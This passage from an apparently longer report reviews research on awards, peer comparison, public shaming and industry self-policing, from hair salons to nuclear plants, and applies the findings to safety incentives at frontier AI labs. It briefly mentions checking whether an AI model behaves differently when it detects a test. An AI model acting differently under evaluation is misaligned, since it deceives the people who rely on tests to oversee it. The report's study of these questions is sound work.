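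In their model, an employee divides time between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. The employee will happily do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and doesn't mind how it is divided because both tasks are equally tiring. If the employer adds a small bonus for the measured task, the employee spends every hour on that task, because an hour on the other earns nothing extra. The employer therefore does best to offer no bonus if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task.

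Esteem could have the same effect as the bonus. Researchers everywhere can see when an AI model sets a record on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, but not when someone spends an afternoon checking whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. A little admiration might be enough to make a researcher who would happily do either job pursue the record. A lab can set a bonus to zero, but it can't stop the rest of the field from admiring a high score.

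The shift is this extreme only because the two tasks compete for the same hours and neither makes the other easier. When the tasks help each other, Holmstrom and Milgrom find a stronger case for rewarding the one that is measured. Some AI research may be like this, since people who understand an AI model well enough to improve it may also be better at finding its flaws.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting tasks that compete for a worker's attention into separate jobs, with strong incentives in the job that is easy to measure and weak ones in the other. A dedicated safety team is roughly this arrangement. It protects time for safety work, but it may also leave most of the visible achievements, and their prestige, to other teams. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that some tasks can't be separated. For example, a worker making parts can always trade care for speed. An engineer who trains an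 AI model and decides which warning signs to look into can make the same trade.

Bénabou and Tirole (2016) argue in *Bonus Culture* that competition for talent pushes companies to offer large bonuses for measurable results. Employers can't directly see who is most productive, but performance pay appeals most to people who expect to perform well, so firms use it to attract them. Firms bid up the bonuses, and employees shift effort away from risk management, cooperation and long-term investment. Sandy Weill, the former head of Citigroup, described the reasoning on Wall Street before the 2008 crisis as "this one's doing it, so how can I not do it". A cap on bonuses can help, unless employers compete in some other way instead. The paper is not about AI, but labs also compete hard for a small number of researchers.

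### Credit for accidents that never happened

Prevention is especially hard to reward because nothing visible happens when it works. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, draw on more than a dozen case studies of companies in industries including oil, chemicals and cars. When managers fell behind their targets, they pushed people to work harder, and people made time by skipping maintenance and improvement. Output rose immediately, so for a while the shortcut looked like good management. Later, equipment broke down more often, which left even less time for maintenance.

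A lab that cuts its safety testing might similarly have several successful launches before anything went wrong. Until then, colleagues would have good reason to admire the team behind them.

The same problem seems to occur on a larger scale in elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though $1 of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, by the paper's estimate.

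In the large national surveys reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), large majorities preferred disaster prevention to relief, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention. Supporting a hypothetical candidate has no real consequences, but real ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures did. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may not hear about prevention, while relief follows a disaster that is already in the news.

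If they are right, the lack of credit for prevention is partly a publicity problem that labs could address. Although a safety team can't point to an accident that didn't happen, it can describe the flaw it found and demonstrate what the AI model would have done without a fix.

### Does high pay at labs spoil the signal?

As it stands, the 2006 model doesn't imply that the high salaries many lab employees earn will stop people from believing in their good motives. In the model, *y* is the reward for the good act itself, so it doesn't include a salary that a researcher receives whether or not she speaks up. If speaking up puts her salary at risk, *y* is negative, and the act is evidence that she cares about something other than money.

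High pay could still affect esteem because outsiders may assume that it attracts people who are greedier than most. In the normal-distribution version of the theory, this assumption lowers outsiders' opinion of lab staff, but a good act raises that opinion by as much as before, because ρ and χ depend on how much people vary and not on their averages. Real observers may be less fair-minded and may dismiss anything a rich person does as public relations. We can't tell from the theory how common that is.

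Canceling a launch might lower the value of lab staff's shares in the company by giving up revenue, or protect it by avoiding a scandal. The model assumes that observers know the reward, but outsiders may not even know whether caution made staff richer or poorer. It also assumes that everyone agrees which act is the good one, but lab staff may disagree about whether delaying a launch is good.

Some staff are clearly rewarded for the safe act. A safety researcher's job is to find dangerous behavior, and her promotion may depend on it. By the model's logic, a warning from her should earn less esteem than the same warning from a colleague whose bonus depends on the launch.

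## Randomized experiments on awards, peer comparison and professional identity

Researchers can measure the effect of recognition only by giving it out at random, because people who win awards were generally doing better work already. The best randomized trials took place in hair salons, schools, doctors' offices and banks, and on Wikipedia, so their relevance to frontier labs depends on how similar the work and the people are.

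### Stars for selling condoms

In late 2009 a public health organization in Lusaka, Zambia, began training hairdressers and barbers to talk to customers about HIV and sell them female condoms. The stylists had to spend time explaining an unfamiliar product that few people wanted, and most of the benefit went to others. In *No margin, no mission?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014) randomly assigned small neighborhoods to four schemes and followed the 771 trained stylists for a year.

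- Volunteers got nothing for their sales.
- A second group kept 10% of the retail price of each pack.
- A third group kept 90%.
- The last group got no money, but each stylist had a "thermometer" display showing their contribution to the health of the community, and a representative stamped a star on it for every pack sold.

Volunteers bought about 7 packs on average to sell, on top of a starter stock. Stylists who earned stars bought 7.7 more packs than the volunteers, while neither payment had a detectable effect. The stars worked about equally well throughout the year, apart from one month after heavy rains, so novelty doesn't explain the result. Most stylists in the trial never restocked, but the stars raised the share who did from 35% to 47%.

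The payments were small, and even the top fifth of sellers on the 90% margin earned only 3.5% of their annual income from condoms. Both payments increased sales among the poorest stylists, and Ashraf and colleagues expect that a large enough payment would have increased sales more than the stars did. The trial therefore shows that recognition can work better than small payments, a finding that is less relevant to someone who holds a lot of stock in a lab.

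Two results suggest that esteem motivated the stylists. First, the stars had more effect where more neighboring salons were collecting them. Five extra salons nearby increased the effect by about 5 packs, and stylists in these denser areas were more likely to display the thermometer. Second, Ashraf and colleagues gave some of the other stylists an identical-looking thermometer that showed average sales in the area instead of the stylist's own. It had no effect, so the original thermometer did not work merely as advertising.

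But the stylists also told the researchers that having a target helped, and that they used their neighbors' thermometers to find successful sellers and ask them for tips. So some of the benefit probably came from feedback and learning.

### An award for an unknown newcomer

Wikipedia allows a cleaner test, because its volunteers mostly edit under pseudonyms and an award to a pseudonym won't help anyone get a job. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, studied 4,007 new editors of the German-language version. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, she removed vandals, advertisers and other unsuitable accounts from the list of newcomers and randomly chose 150 of the remaining editors to receive an award. Each winner got a message and a picture of an edelweiss on their discussion page, and a place on a public list of winners. Several respected editors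 publicly endorsed the award. The winners didn't know they had been chosen partly at random.

The main outcome was whether the newcomers came back and made at least one edit.

| Period after the award | Winners who were active | Other newcomers who were active |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| First quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
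| Fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

The difference was statistically significant for a year and then disappeared. That is a long time for a single message to have an effect, although it may not have been the only cause. Some winners received a higher award in the first two quarters, and others may have attracted friendly attention from experienced editors.

The winners also did more of Wikipedia's dull work. In the first month, 19% of them joined discussions with other editors, compared with 13% of the other newcomers. Gallus takes this as a sign that they had started to see themselves as members of the community, which is close to professional identity at work. About 6% displayed the award on their profile. More may have cared about status but thought it boastful to display the award.

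Gallus warns against relying too much on one surprising result. She calculates that someone who gave the idea a 5% chance of being right before the trial should raise that to about 51% afterwards, and someone who started at 20% should raise it to about 83%.

### Pay works better in private

In Lusaka, customers couldn't see which stylists were getting a margin, so the payments were unlikely to hurt the stylists' image. A laboratory experiment at Princeton University made both effort and pay visible, so it could test whether, as Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts, a good act reflects less well on people when they are rewarded for it.

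The 161 students had up to five minutes to press two keys in turn, over and over, to earn money for a charity. The first 200 pairs of keystrokes earned a cent each, and later ones earned less. Some students also received the same amount for themselves. In the public version, they had to tell the others in the room at the end how much they had raised and whether they had made money from it. These are the average numbers of pairs for students working for the Red Cross:

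| | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Donation only | 517 | 900 |
| Donation and personal pay | 737 | 814 |

Without pay, an audience raised effort by about three quarters. Pay raised effort by more than 40% in private but made no significant difference in public. Another group, offered large cash bonuses for typing fast, averaged 1,290 pairs, so the students working in public had not reached their maximum speed. Students working for the National Rifle Association, which most Princeton students disliked, tried no harder in public than in private, so the audience effect was not just a matter of showing off typing speed.

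In a similar study at a gym at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 151 people rode exercise bikes for charity. Pay added just over half a mile to the average distance when people rode in private and nothing when they rode in public. The researchers introduced the payments partway through instead of assigning them at random, so this is weaker evidence.

Paying people in public didn't make them do more in either study, but neither shows that it made them do significantly less. The sums were tiny and the task lasted minutes, so we can't tell from these results how a researcher would respond to a large, well-known bonus for reporting problems.

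### The certificate that increased absences

In *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards*, Robinson, Gallus and colleagues tested school attendance awards on 15,329 Californian students in grades 6 to 12 who had perfect attendance in at least one month of fall 2015. In late January 2016, they sent a third of the students a surprise certificate for their perfect month. Another third got a letter offering a certificate for perfect attendance in February, and the rest got nothing.

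The surprise certificate reduced attendance. Students who got it missed 8.3% more school in February than those who got nothing, a difference of about 0.06 days per student. By March the difference was no longer statistically significant. The offer of a certificate had no effect on average in February, but in March, after the offer had expired, students who had received it missed 8.9% more school than those who got nothing. The March comparison was not part of the original study plan, so it deserves less weight than the February one.

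To find out why, Robinson and colleagues asked 311 young adults to imagine being one of these students. Of those who imagined getting no letter, 38% thought they had missed less school than their classmates, compared with 65% of those who imagined the offer and 93% of those who imagined the surprise certificate. This last group also thought the school had expected less of them. They seem to have reasoned that a school wouldn't give a certificate for something everyone does. Students who believe they have already done more than their share may feel entitled to a day off.

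In a separate survey, only 2% of teachers correctly predicted that a surprise award would lead students to attend less often. Carly Robinson, who led the research, told Quartz that she hesitated to generalize, but that rewarding expected behavior "sends the message that something you should do every day is not expected."

The Wikipedia award was also a surprise, and it had the opposite effect. One likely reason is that editing Wikipedia is voluntary, so newcomers couldn't take the award as a sign that they had done more than was required. They may also have wanted to join the community that gave the award, whereas the students already belonged to their school and may not have cared much what the county education office thought of them. The school certificates went to students' homes, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of honoring someone in front of their classmates.

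If a lab gave out certificates for reporting test results honestly, staff might conclude that many of their colleagues don't. Honest reporting would then seem, in Bénabou and Tirole's terms, admirable rather than respectable, and people feel less ashamed of failing to do something admirable. An award for finding a dangerous flaw that everyone else missed carries less of this risk, because nobody expects every researcher to find one.

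Awards can also discourage people who were already behaving well. Robinson and colleagues describe a study in which a workplace attendance award briefly improved the attendance of employees who had often been absent, but reduced the motivation of those with excellent records, possibly because it ignored their past attendance. A lab that starts honoring caution could similarly offend staff who have been careful for years.

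### Doctors who prescribe too many antibiotics

Doctors resemble AI researchers more than students or hairdressers do, because they have long training, good incomes and a habit of relying on their own judgment. Overprescribing antibiotics is also a problem similar to AI safety. Antibiotics don't work against colds and other viral infections, but prescribing one can be the easiest way to end an appointment. Each unnecessary prescription helps resistant bacteria spread, and many of the people harmed will never meet the doctor who wrote it.

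*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker et al., 2016) tested three interventions over 18 months with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Each practice received none, one or several of them.

- *Peer comparison.* Every month, clinicians got an email that told them whether they were a "Top Performer", meaning one of the 10% with the lowest rates of unnecessary prescribing.
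- *Written justification.* When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for an infection that didn't call for one, the software asked for a reason. The answer went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the clinician left it blank, the record said that they had given no justification.
- *Suggested alternatives.* The software listed other treatments. This involved no social pressure, and its effect was not statistically significant.

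Unnecessary prescribing fell from 24.1% of the relevant visits to 13.1% at the practices that got none of the three remedies. It fell further with written justification, from 23.2% to 5.2%, and with peer comparison, from 19.9% to 3.7%. After subtracting the decline at the practices without a remedy, written justification reduced prescribing by 7.0 percentage points and peer comparison by 5.2.

The comparison practices also improved. MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* quotes the researchers as saying that these clinicians had chosen to join a trial and knew they were being monitored. If that made them more careful, the trial understates the effect of being watched. But they had also taken a short course on when to prescribe antibiotics, and prescribing habits may have been changing anyway.

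A smaller pilot had already tested the same three remedies. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, Persell and colleagues (2016) found that prescribing for infections that didn't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but they couldn't link the fall to any of the remedies. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a 2020 review, notes that the later trial had more statistical power. The pilot may have been too small to detect the remedies' effects, especially when almost everyone in it was improving.

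#### After the emails stopped

Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the practices in the larger trial for a year after the interventions ended. At practices where clinicians had been writing justifications, unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, which was no longer significantly different from the 11.8% at the comparison practices. Where clinicians had been getting peer comparisons, it rose from 4.8% to 6.3% and stayed significantly below the comparison rate.

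The effect of the justifications wore off even though colleagues could read them, while the effect of the monthly rankings, which arrived by private email, persisted. Linder and colleagues suggest that the rankings may have led clinicians to make careful prescribing part of their professional self-image. If so, the emails worked partly by changing how doctors saw themselves, and that change could outlast the emails. The evidence is indirect, since the trial measured prescriptions and not self-image. The doctors may also just have lost the habit of prescribing.

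#### A letter to England's heaviest prescribers

The trials in Boston and Los Angeles relied on volunteers, but *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics in general practice* (Hallsworth et al., 2016) studied 1,581 English practices that hadn't signed up. All were in the top fifth of their local area for antibiotic prescribing. Half received a letter from England's Chief Medical Officer telling their doctors that 80% of practices in the area prescribed fewer antibiotics than they did.

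Over the next six months, practices that got the single letter dispensed about 127 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients, compared with 131 at the others. The 3.3% reduction was small for each practice but added up to an estimated 73,000 fewer items.

The letter was private, unlike the report cards on surgeons that some American states publish, so patients and colleagues elsewhere couldn't hold the figures against anyone. But it came from the government's most senior medical adviser, and some doctors may have worried more about an inspection than about what their peers thought.

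Writing only to heavy prescribers was probably sensible, because a light prescriber who learned that she compared well might have become less careful. Gallus cites evidence from an online community that people who learn they contribute more than average can decide they have done enough. A lab that ranked its teams on safety work would face the same problem with the top-ranked teams.

#### Professors and their deadlines

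Among the people studied in these experiments, academics who review papers for journals are the most similar to research staff at labs. *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) reports an experiment with 1,500 reviewers for an economics journal. Some had a shorter deadline, some were offered $100 for meeting it, and some were told that the journal would publish how long they took.

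Publishing reviewers' turnaround times had a smaller effect than the deadline or the cash, but it worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to the other two. Senior lab researchers are also secure and well paid, and many know the people who would read such a list. The experiment found no sign that cash crowded out goodwill, since reviewers who had received it were no slower after the payments stopped. However, the experiment only tested punctuality, and submitting a report on time rarely antagonizes anyone.

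### Reminding bankers of their jobs

Professional identity can guide people even when nobody else can judge them, but whether it makes them behave well depends on the profession. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) tested this with 128 employees of a large international bank.

The bankers tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. They knew in advance which side would win each time, and each winning toss could be worth about $20. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports from the whole group should have averaged close to 50% wins. Before the tosses, some bankers answered questions about their work at the bank, while the others answered questions about their free time, such as how much television they watched.

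Bankers who had been thinking about their free time reported winning 51.6% of their coin tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reporting. Those who had been thinking about work reported winning 58.2%. If half of all tosses lost, the first group reported about 3% of its losing tosses as wins, and the second group about 16%. Reminding people from other industries of their jobs did not make them cheat more.

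The bankers reminded of their work were also more likely to agree that social status depends mainly on financial success. This fits the idea that people behave according to what their occupation admires. But the reminder may have worked simply by making them think about money.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the test with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in cheating. Bankers may differ between countries or types of bank, or the original result may have been partly due to chance. In a reply, Cohn and colleagues suggested that banks with a poor culture may refuse to take part in such studies, and many banks had turned Rahwan and colleagues down. This objection is reasonable, but it makes the original claim hard to test, and the original result also came from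 a single bank that had agreed to take part.

Both studies suggest that a strong professional identity isn't necessarily a safeguard. If AI researchers mostly admire each other for building powerful models, appealing to their pride as AI researchers could make them less cautious. The studies don't establish that bankers are dishonest, or that reminding people of their jobs reliably changes what they do. Both measured behavior only minutes after the reminder, so they can't show how years in an occupation affect people.

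### What carries over to labs

The antibiotic trials had three advantages that trials on many safety decisions would lack. Clinicians often see patients with coughs and colds, so there is plenty of behavior to measure. Medical guidelines specify which infections don't need antibiotics, so few doctors would defend the prescriptions in question. Doctors also lose little by not prescribing an antibiotic, though a patient may be disappointed.

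Some work at labs is like this, such as finishing required tests before a deadline and promptly looking into automated warnings. Labs could easily copy the written justification, using software that requires a reason when an engineer wants to skip a test or dismiss a warning and shows that reason to colleagues. Judging by what happened to the doctors, a lab would have to keep this running permanently.

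Deciding whether to delay a launch is very different. A lab makes this decision only a few times a year, and capable people disagree about the right answer even afterwards. Nobody could email a chief executive to say that 80% of comparable leaders would have waited, because there are so few comparable leaders and their situations differ so much.

These trials also required little personal sacrifice. The stylists gave up a few minutes with a customer, and a Wikipedia editor counted as active after one edit. No participant had to obstruct their employer's plans, anger their team or risk their job. An award that persuades people to do slightly more of an easy task may have no effect on someone who could lose their career.

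Some evidence suggests that well-paid people will give up a lot for recognition. Ashraf and colleagues mention a study of a software company that gave employees a gold star and company-wide recognition if they reached an annual target. The data suggested that employees gave up about $27,000 in revenue to get the star. The company did not assign the stars at random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. The target was also for employees' ordinary work, not for anything that would slow the company down.

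The trials also measure average effects, which suits antibiotic prescribing because every avoided prescription helps a little. At a lab, one hidden result could matter more than hundreds of careful reports. A program that made most staff slightly more careful would look successful in a trial even if it did not affect the manager most likely to hide something.

Labs could learn more by running their own trials. A large lab makes enough routine decisions to compare teams that get private feedback, public recognition or neither, and it could check the results again a year after the program ended. To learn whether people will report bad news, it could plant known flaws in test models and count how many senior management hears about. Major launch decisions are too rare for such trials, so the evidence on those has to come from how people behaved in actual launches.

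## Studies of industries that published safety records or policed one another

Companies care about their public image too, but researchers can't randomly assign bad publicity to see how companies respond. The closest substitute is a rule that makes publicity depend partly on chance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that inspects workplaces for hazards, adopted such a rule in 2009.

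### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied how other employers reacted. He gives the example of a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, whose regional OSHA office already used a cutoff. OSHA fined the plant $73,275 in April 2009 and began its release by suggesting that the plant was not committed to protecting its workers. The local paper ran the story the same day.

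A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 penalty, but much more likely to end up in the news. OSHA did not announce the cutoffs, so employers couldn't aim to stay just below them. Johnson checked that workplaces on either side of a cutoff had similar histories of inspections and violations. He then looked at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometers, whose managers were likely to see the story.

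Regional offices didn't always follow the rule, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. At inspections over the next three years, neighbors of workplaces just above the cutoff had 0.40 fewer violations than neighbors of those just below it. If the additional press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24), a 73% reduction from the average of 2.3. By comparison, a typical OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

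The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a drop of about 0.4 violations to the elimination of all of them. But the effect lasted for the full three years, and serious accidents at neighboring workplaces also became less common.

The effect was weaker at greater distances but reached many more employers. In slides on the study, Johnson estimates that workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometers improved about three quarters as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each one. Adding up these improvements, he calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release. In a 2017 draft he put the number at 40 or more, so the figure depends a good deal on the method.

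#### What the employers feared

Johnson's evidence suggests that something other than shame explains this effect. He split the sample by the strength of local labor unions. Where unions were strong, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometers, while the estimated effect was almost exactly zero where they were weak. He found the same pattern when he compared states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions.

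Johnson concludes that employers became safer to avoid "costly responses from workers." Workers who read about hazards at a nearby plant might quit, ask for higher pay or demand repairs, and they can press those demands harder where unions are strong. This explanation relies on reputation and bargaining power rather than esteem, since a manager who simply dreaded disgrace in the local paper should have responded whether unions were strong or weak.

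Esteem could still have had some effect. The estimate for areas with weak unions is too uncertain to rule out a fall of one violation per inspection, and those areas may differ from the others in politics or in the kinds of employers they have. Managers may also have feared losing customers. In an article from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Johnson notes that Starbucks dropped a flavoring supplier a week after OSHA publicized the supplier's violations. He also recalls a former OSHA director's remark that companies worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine. The remark leaves open which consequences of publicity they feared.

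Johnson found that violations of the rules named in the release and violations of other rules each fell by 0.22 per inspection, so employers weren't just learning what OSHA was looking for and fixing those hazards. They may, however, have expected more inspections of every kind.

Lab researchers often have more bargaining power than factory workers, because several rich companies want to hire them. Bad publicity about safety could therefore lead staff to leave a lab or force it to pay them more. But the workers in Johnson's study were protecting themselves from injury and illness. Lab employees are usually in no more danger from a reckless launch than anyone else, so they would have to pressure their employer mainly for other people's sake. Many also own shares that would lose value in a scandal.

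### Heart surgeons and their report cards

Factory managers learn little about their own performance from a press release about their factory. Surgeons can learn more from published records, because they know which of their patients died but not how they compare with other surgeons whose patients were equally ill. In the early 1990s, Pennsylvania and New York began publishing this comparison for heart bypass operations, naming individual surgeons.

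In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, Kolstad (2013) used Pennsylvania's report cards to separate two reasons a surgeon might improve. One is money, since a poor score could drive patients away. He estimated this incentive by using patients' choices of surgeon to predict how much business each surgeon stood to gain or lose. The other is the wish to do the job well, which he measured by how much the report cards changed what surgeons could know about their standing among their peers, apart from any effect on demand.

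Kolstad found that surgeons responded four times as strongly to news about their own standing as to the financial incentive their scores created. Suppose two surgeons each stand to lose five patients a year because of their scores, but one already suspected that she was below average and the other thought she was among the best. If they cared only about business, both would respond in the same way, so a difference between their responses would reflect the news about their standing.

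This is some of the best evidence that skilled, well-paid professionals care about how they compare with their peers. The ratio compares only the incentives that this report card created, so it doesn't show that money hardly matters to surgeons. If few patients read the scores, a bad score would have lost a surgeon little business.

The study also doesn't show whose opinion the surgeons cared about. A surgeon with a bad score may have been embarrassed in front of colleagues, privately ashamed, or just made aware of a problem she wanted to fix. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post that draws on two other studies, suggests that report cards improve quality only when the public can see them. If so, surgeons may be responding to some audience, or to money. But the monthly emails that reduced antibiotic prescribing were private,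 so publication isn't always necessary.

#### Patients whom surgeons turned away

Surgeons can also improve their scores by operating on healthier people. The states adjusted the death rates for how ill patients were, but a surgeon who examines someone can see risks that aren't in the records. A few unlucky deaths could also put a good surgeon at the bottom of the list, and the shame would probably hurt more than an equally lucky year would help. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of report cards.

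Dranove and colleagues tested whether this harmed patients by comparing elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. They included everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon then agreed to operate, so that surgeons couldn't change who was in the sample by refusing operations. If they had looked only at people who had bypass surgery, the report cards would have appeared to save lives.

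The report cards led to more bypass operations, but only for healthier patients. The sicker patients, those who had already been in hospital in the year before the heart attack, did worse:

- Readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%.
- Repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, from 5.5%.
- Deaths also rose in one version of the analysis, by 0.8 points, but not significantly in the other.

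One benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, where the care may have been better. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end in 1994, so the study would have missed any later improvement in surgeons' skills.

The two studies are compatible. Surgeons who care about their standing may become better surgeons, avoid difficult patients, or both, so Kolstad's larger number isn't enough to show that patients were better off. Similarly, a lab that wants a good safety record can fix a dangerous behavior in its model or avoid the tests most likely to reveal one. Ranking labs by how few problems they report would reward both equally. Dranove and colleagues could detect that surgeons were avoiding difficult patients because hospitals record every heart attack patient they admit, but nobody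 outside a lab has a list of the tests it decided not to run.

### Nuclear executives in a closed room

Press releases and report cards depend on a government to collect the facts. Some industries have instead tried to judge their own members, and the best-known success is American nuclear power.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran the country's reactors responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that they fund and that inspects all their plants. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that INPO's first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an extraordinary safety record. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other plants, typically visit each plant about every two years,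 spend days watching people work, and give the plant a rating.

INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with other executives. *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, published by Reliabilityweb, describes an annual conference for the industry's leaders. In a closed session, INPO shows the chief executives a list of their companies ranked from best to worst. This audience is about as close to Brennan and Pettit's ideal as a real industry gets, because it is small, its members understand the work, and each of them wants the others' respect.

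Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on well over a hundred interviews to explain how the nuclear power industry changed. The title refers to executives' sense that an accident at any one plant could ruin all of them. The top-ranked chief executive therefore had a selfish reason to care about the lowest-ranked one. Rees credits INPO with making the industry much safer.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to embarrassment. All the plants belonged to INPO, so Rees had no outsiders to compare them with, and several other things changed after 1979. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasizes new regulations and stricter enforcement. INPO's ratings also had financial consequences, because the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Safe plants tend to run with fewer interruptions, which makes their owners money.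 Interviews can show that executives found the ranking painful, but people aren't always good at judging which of several pressures changed their behavior.

Sources disagree about the regulator's role. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet." However, Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* accuses the NRC of giving in to the industry, and quotes an NRC official complaining in 1987 that the agency "did not have to buckle to industry pressure."

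If the NRC was that weak, peer pressure deserves more of the credit for any improvement. But a plant's owner will fear even a timid regulator if it can close the plant. In 1985 an NRC commissioner said the Commission put the chance of another severe accident in the next twenty years at about 50-50. None happened, but at those odds there was about a 50% chance of that even without any improvement.

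### A velvet glove for the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched a program called Responsible Care and required all its members to join. The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbors.

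The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. A company had to make "ongoing reduction of wastes" and could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results to the association, signed by its chief executive. The association did not require anyone outside the company to check them. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

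The association could, however, use peer pressure. It held thousands of meetings a year at which members could exchange information and leading companies could press the laggards to improve, and it considered reputation and shaming its most effective tools. The program therefore tested whether companies will police each other through disapproval alone.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

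Companies with dirtier factories were more likely to be members of the program. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so their results don't establish that the program made things worse. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but most of the acceleration after 1990 came from companies outside the program.

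King and Lenox suggest that membership worked partly as a "smoke screen." When every member displays the same commitment, outsiders can't tell the careful companies from the careless ones, so a careless company has more to gain from joining. In this report's terms, the program made safetywashing easy. The companies had also come together over a threat to their image rather than to the environment, so they could meet it by changing what people thought.

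These results don't show that peers' disapproval is useless. Members graded themselves, so their peers often had little reliable information to judge them by. The emissions data also don't cover accidents, where the codes may have done more good. And the companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed in ways the statistics didn't capture. The study does show that promises, meetings and the chance of embarrassment were not enough to make members stand out on the measure the public cared about most.

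The industry later tightened the program. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security program with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said that effective schemes are more likely than ineffective ones to have outside pressure from campaigners or governments, and clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties.

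### Which conditions frontier labs meet

The nuclear power and chemical industries differed in several ways at once, so comparing them can't prove which difference mattered most. Still, the differences are a useful checklist for anyone who hopes AI labs will police one another.

| Condition | Nuclear plants | Chemical companies | Frontier labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate after an accident | Strong | Moderate, spread over many companies | Partial, because a rival's failure can also win customers |
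| Detailed inspection | Regular visits by expert teams | Self-assessment | Some outside evaluators, but no common inspections |
| Regulator behind the peers | Can close a plant | Enforces pollution law, not the codes | Substantial powers in Europe, much weaker ones in the US |
| Insurers behind the peers | Require membership and use the ratings | Not part of the program | No comparable role |
| Power to exclude | Serious, since it threatens insurance | Existed on paper | No industry body that could use it |

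**Shared fate.** A disaster at one of the few frontier labs could bring strict rules for all of them, but only a very large accident would clearly hurt every lab. A lab benefits from a rival's smaller embarrassments, because a business that stops trusting one lab's model can switch to another's within days. Nuclear utilities mostly served their own regions, so they couldn't win over each other's customers after a bad report. Labs therefore have less reason than utilities did to help each other with ordinary failings, which are most of what INPO's inspectors look for.

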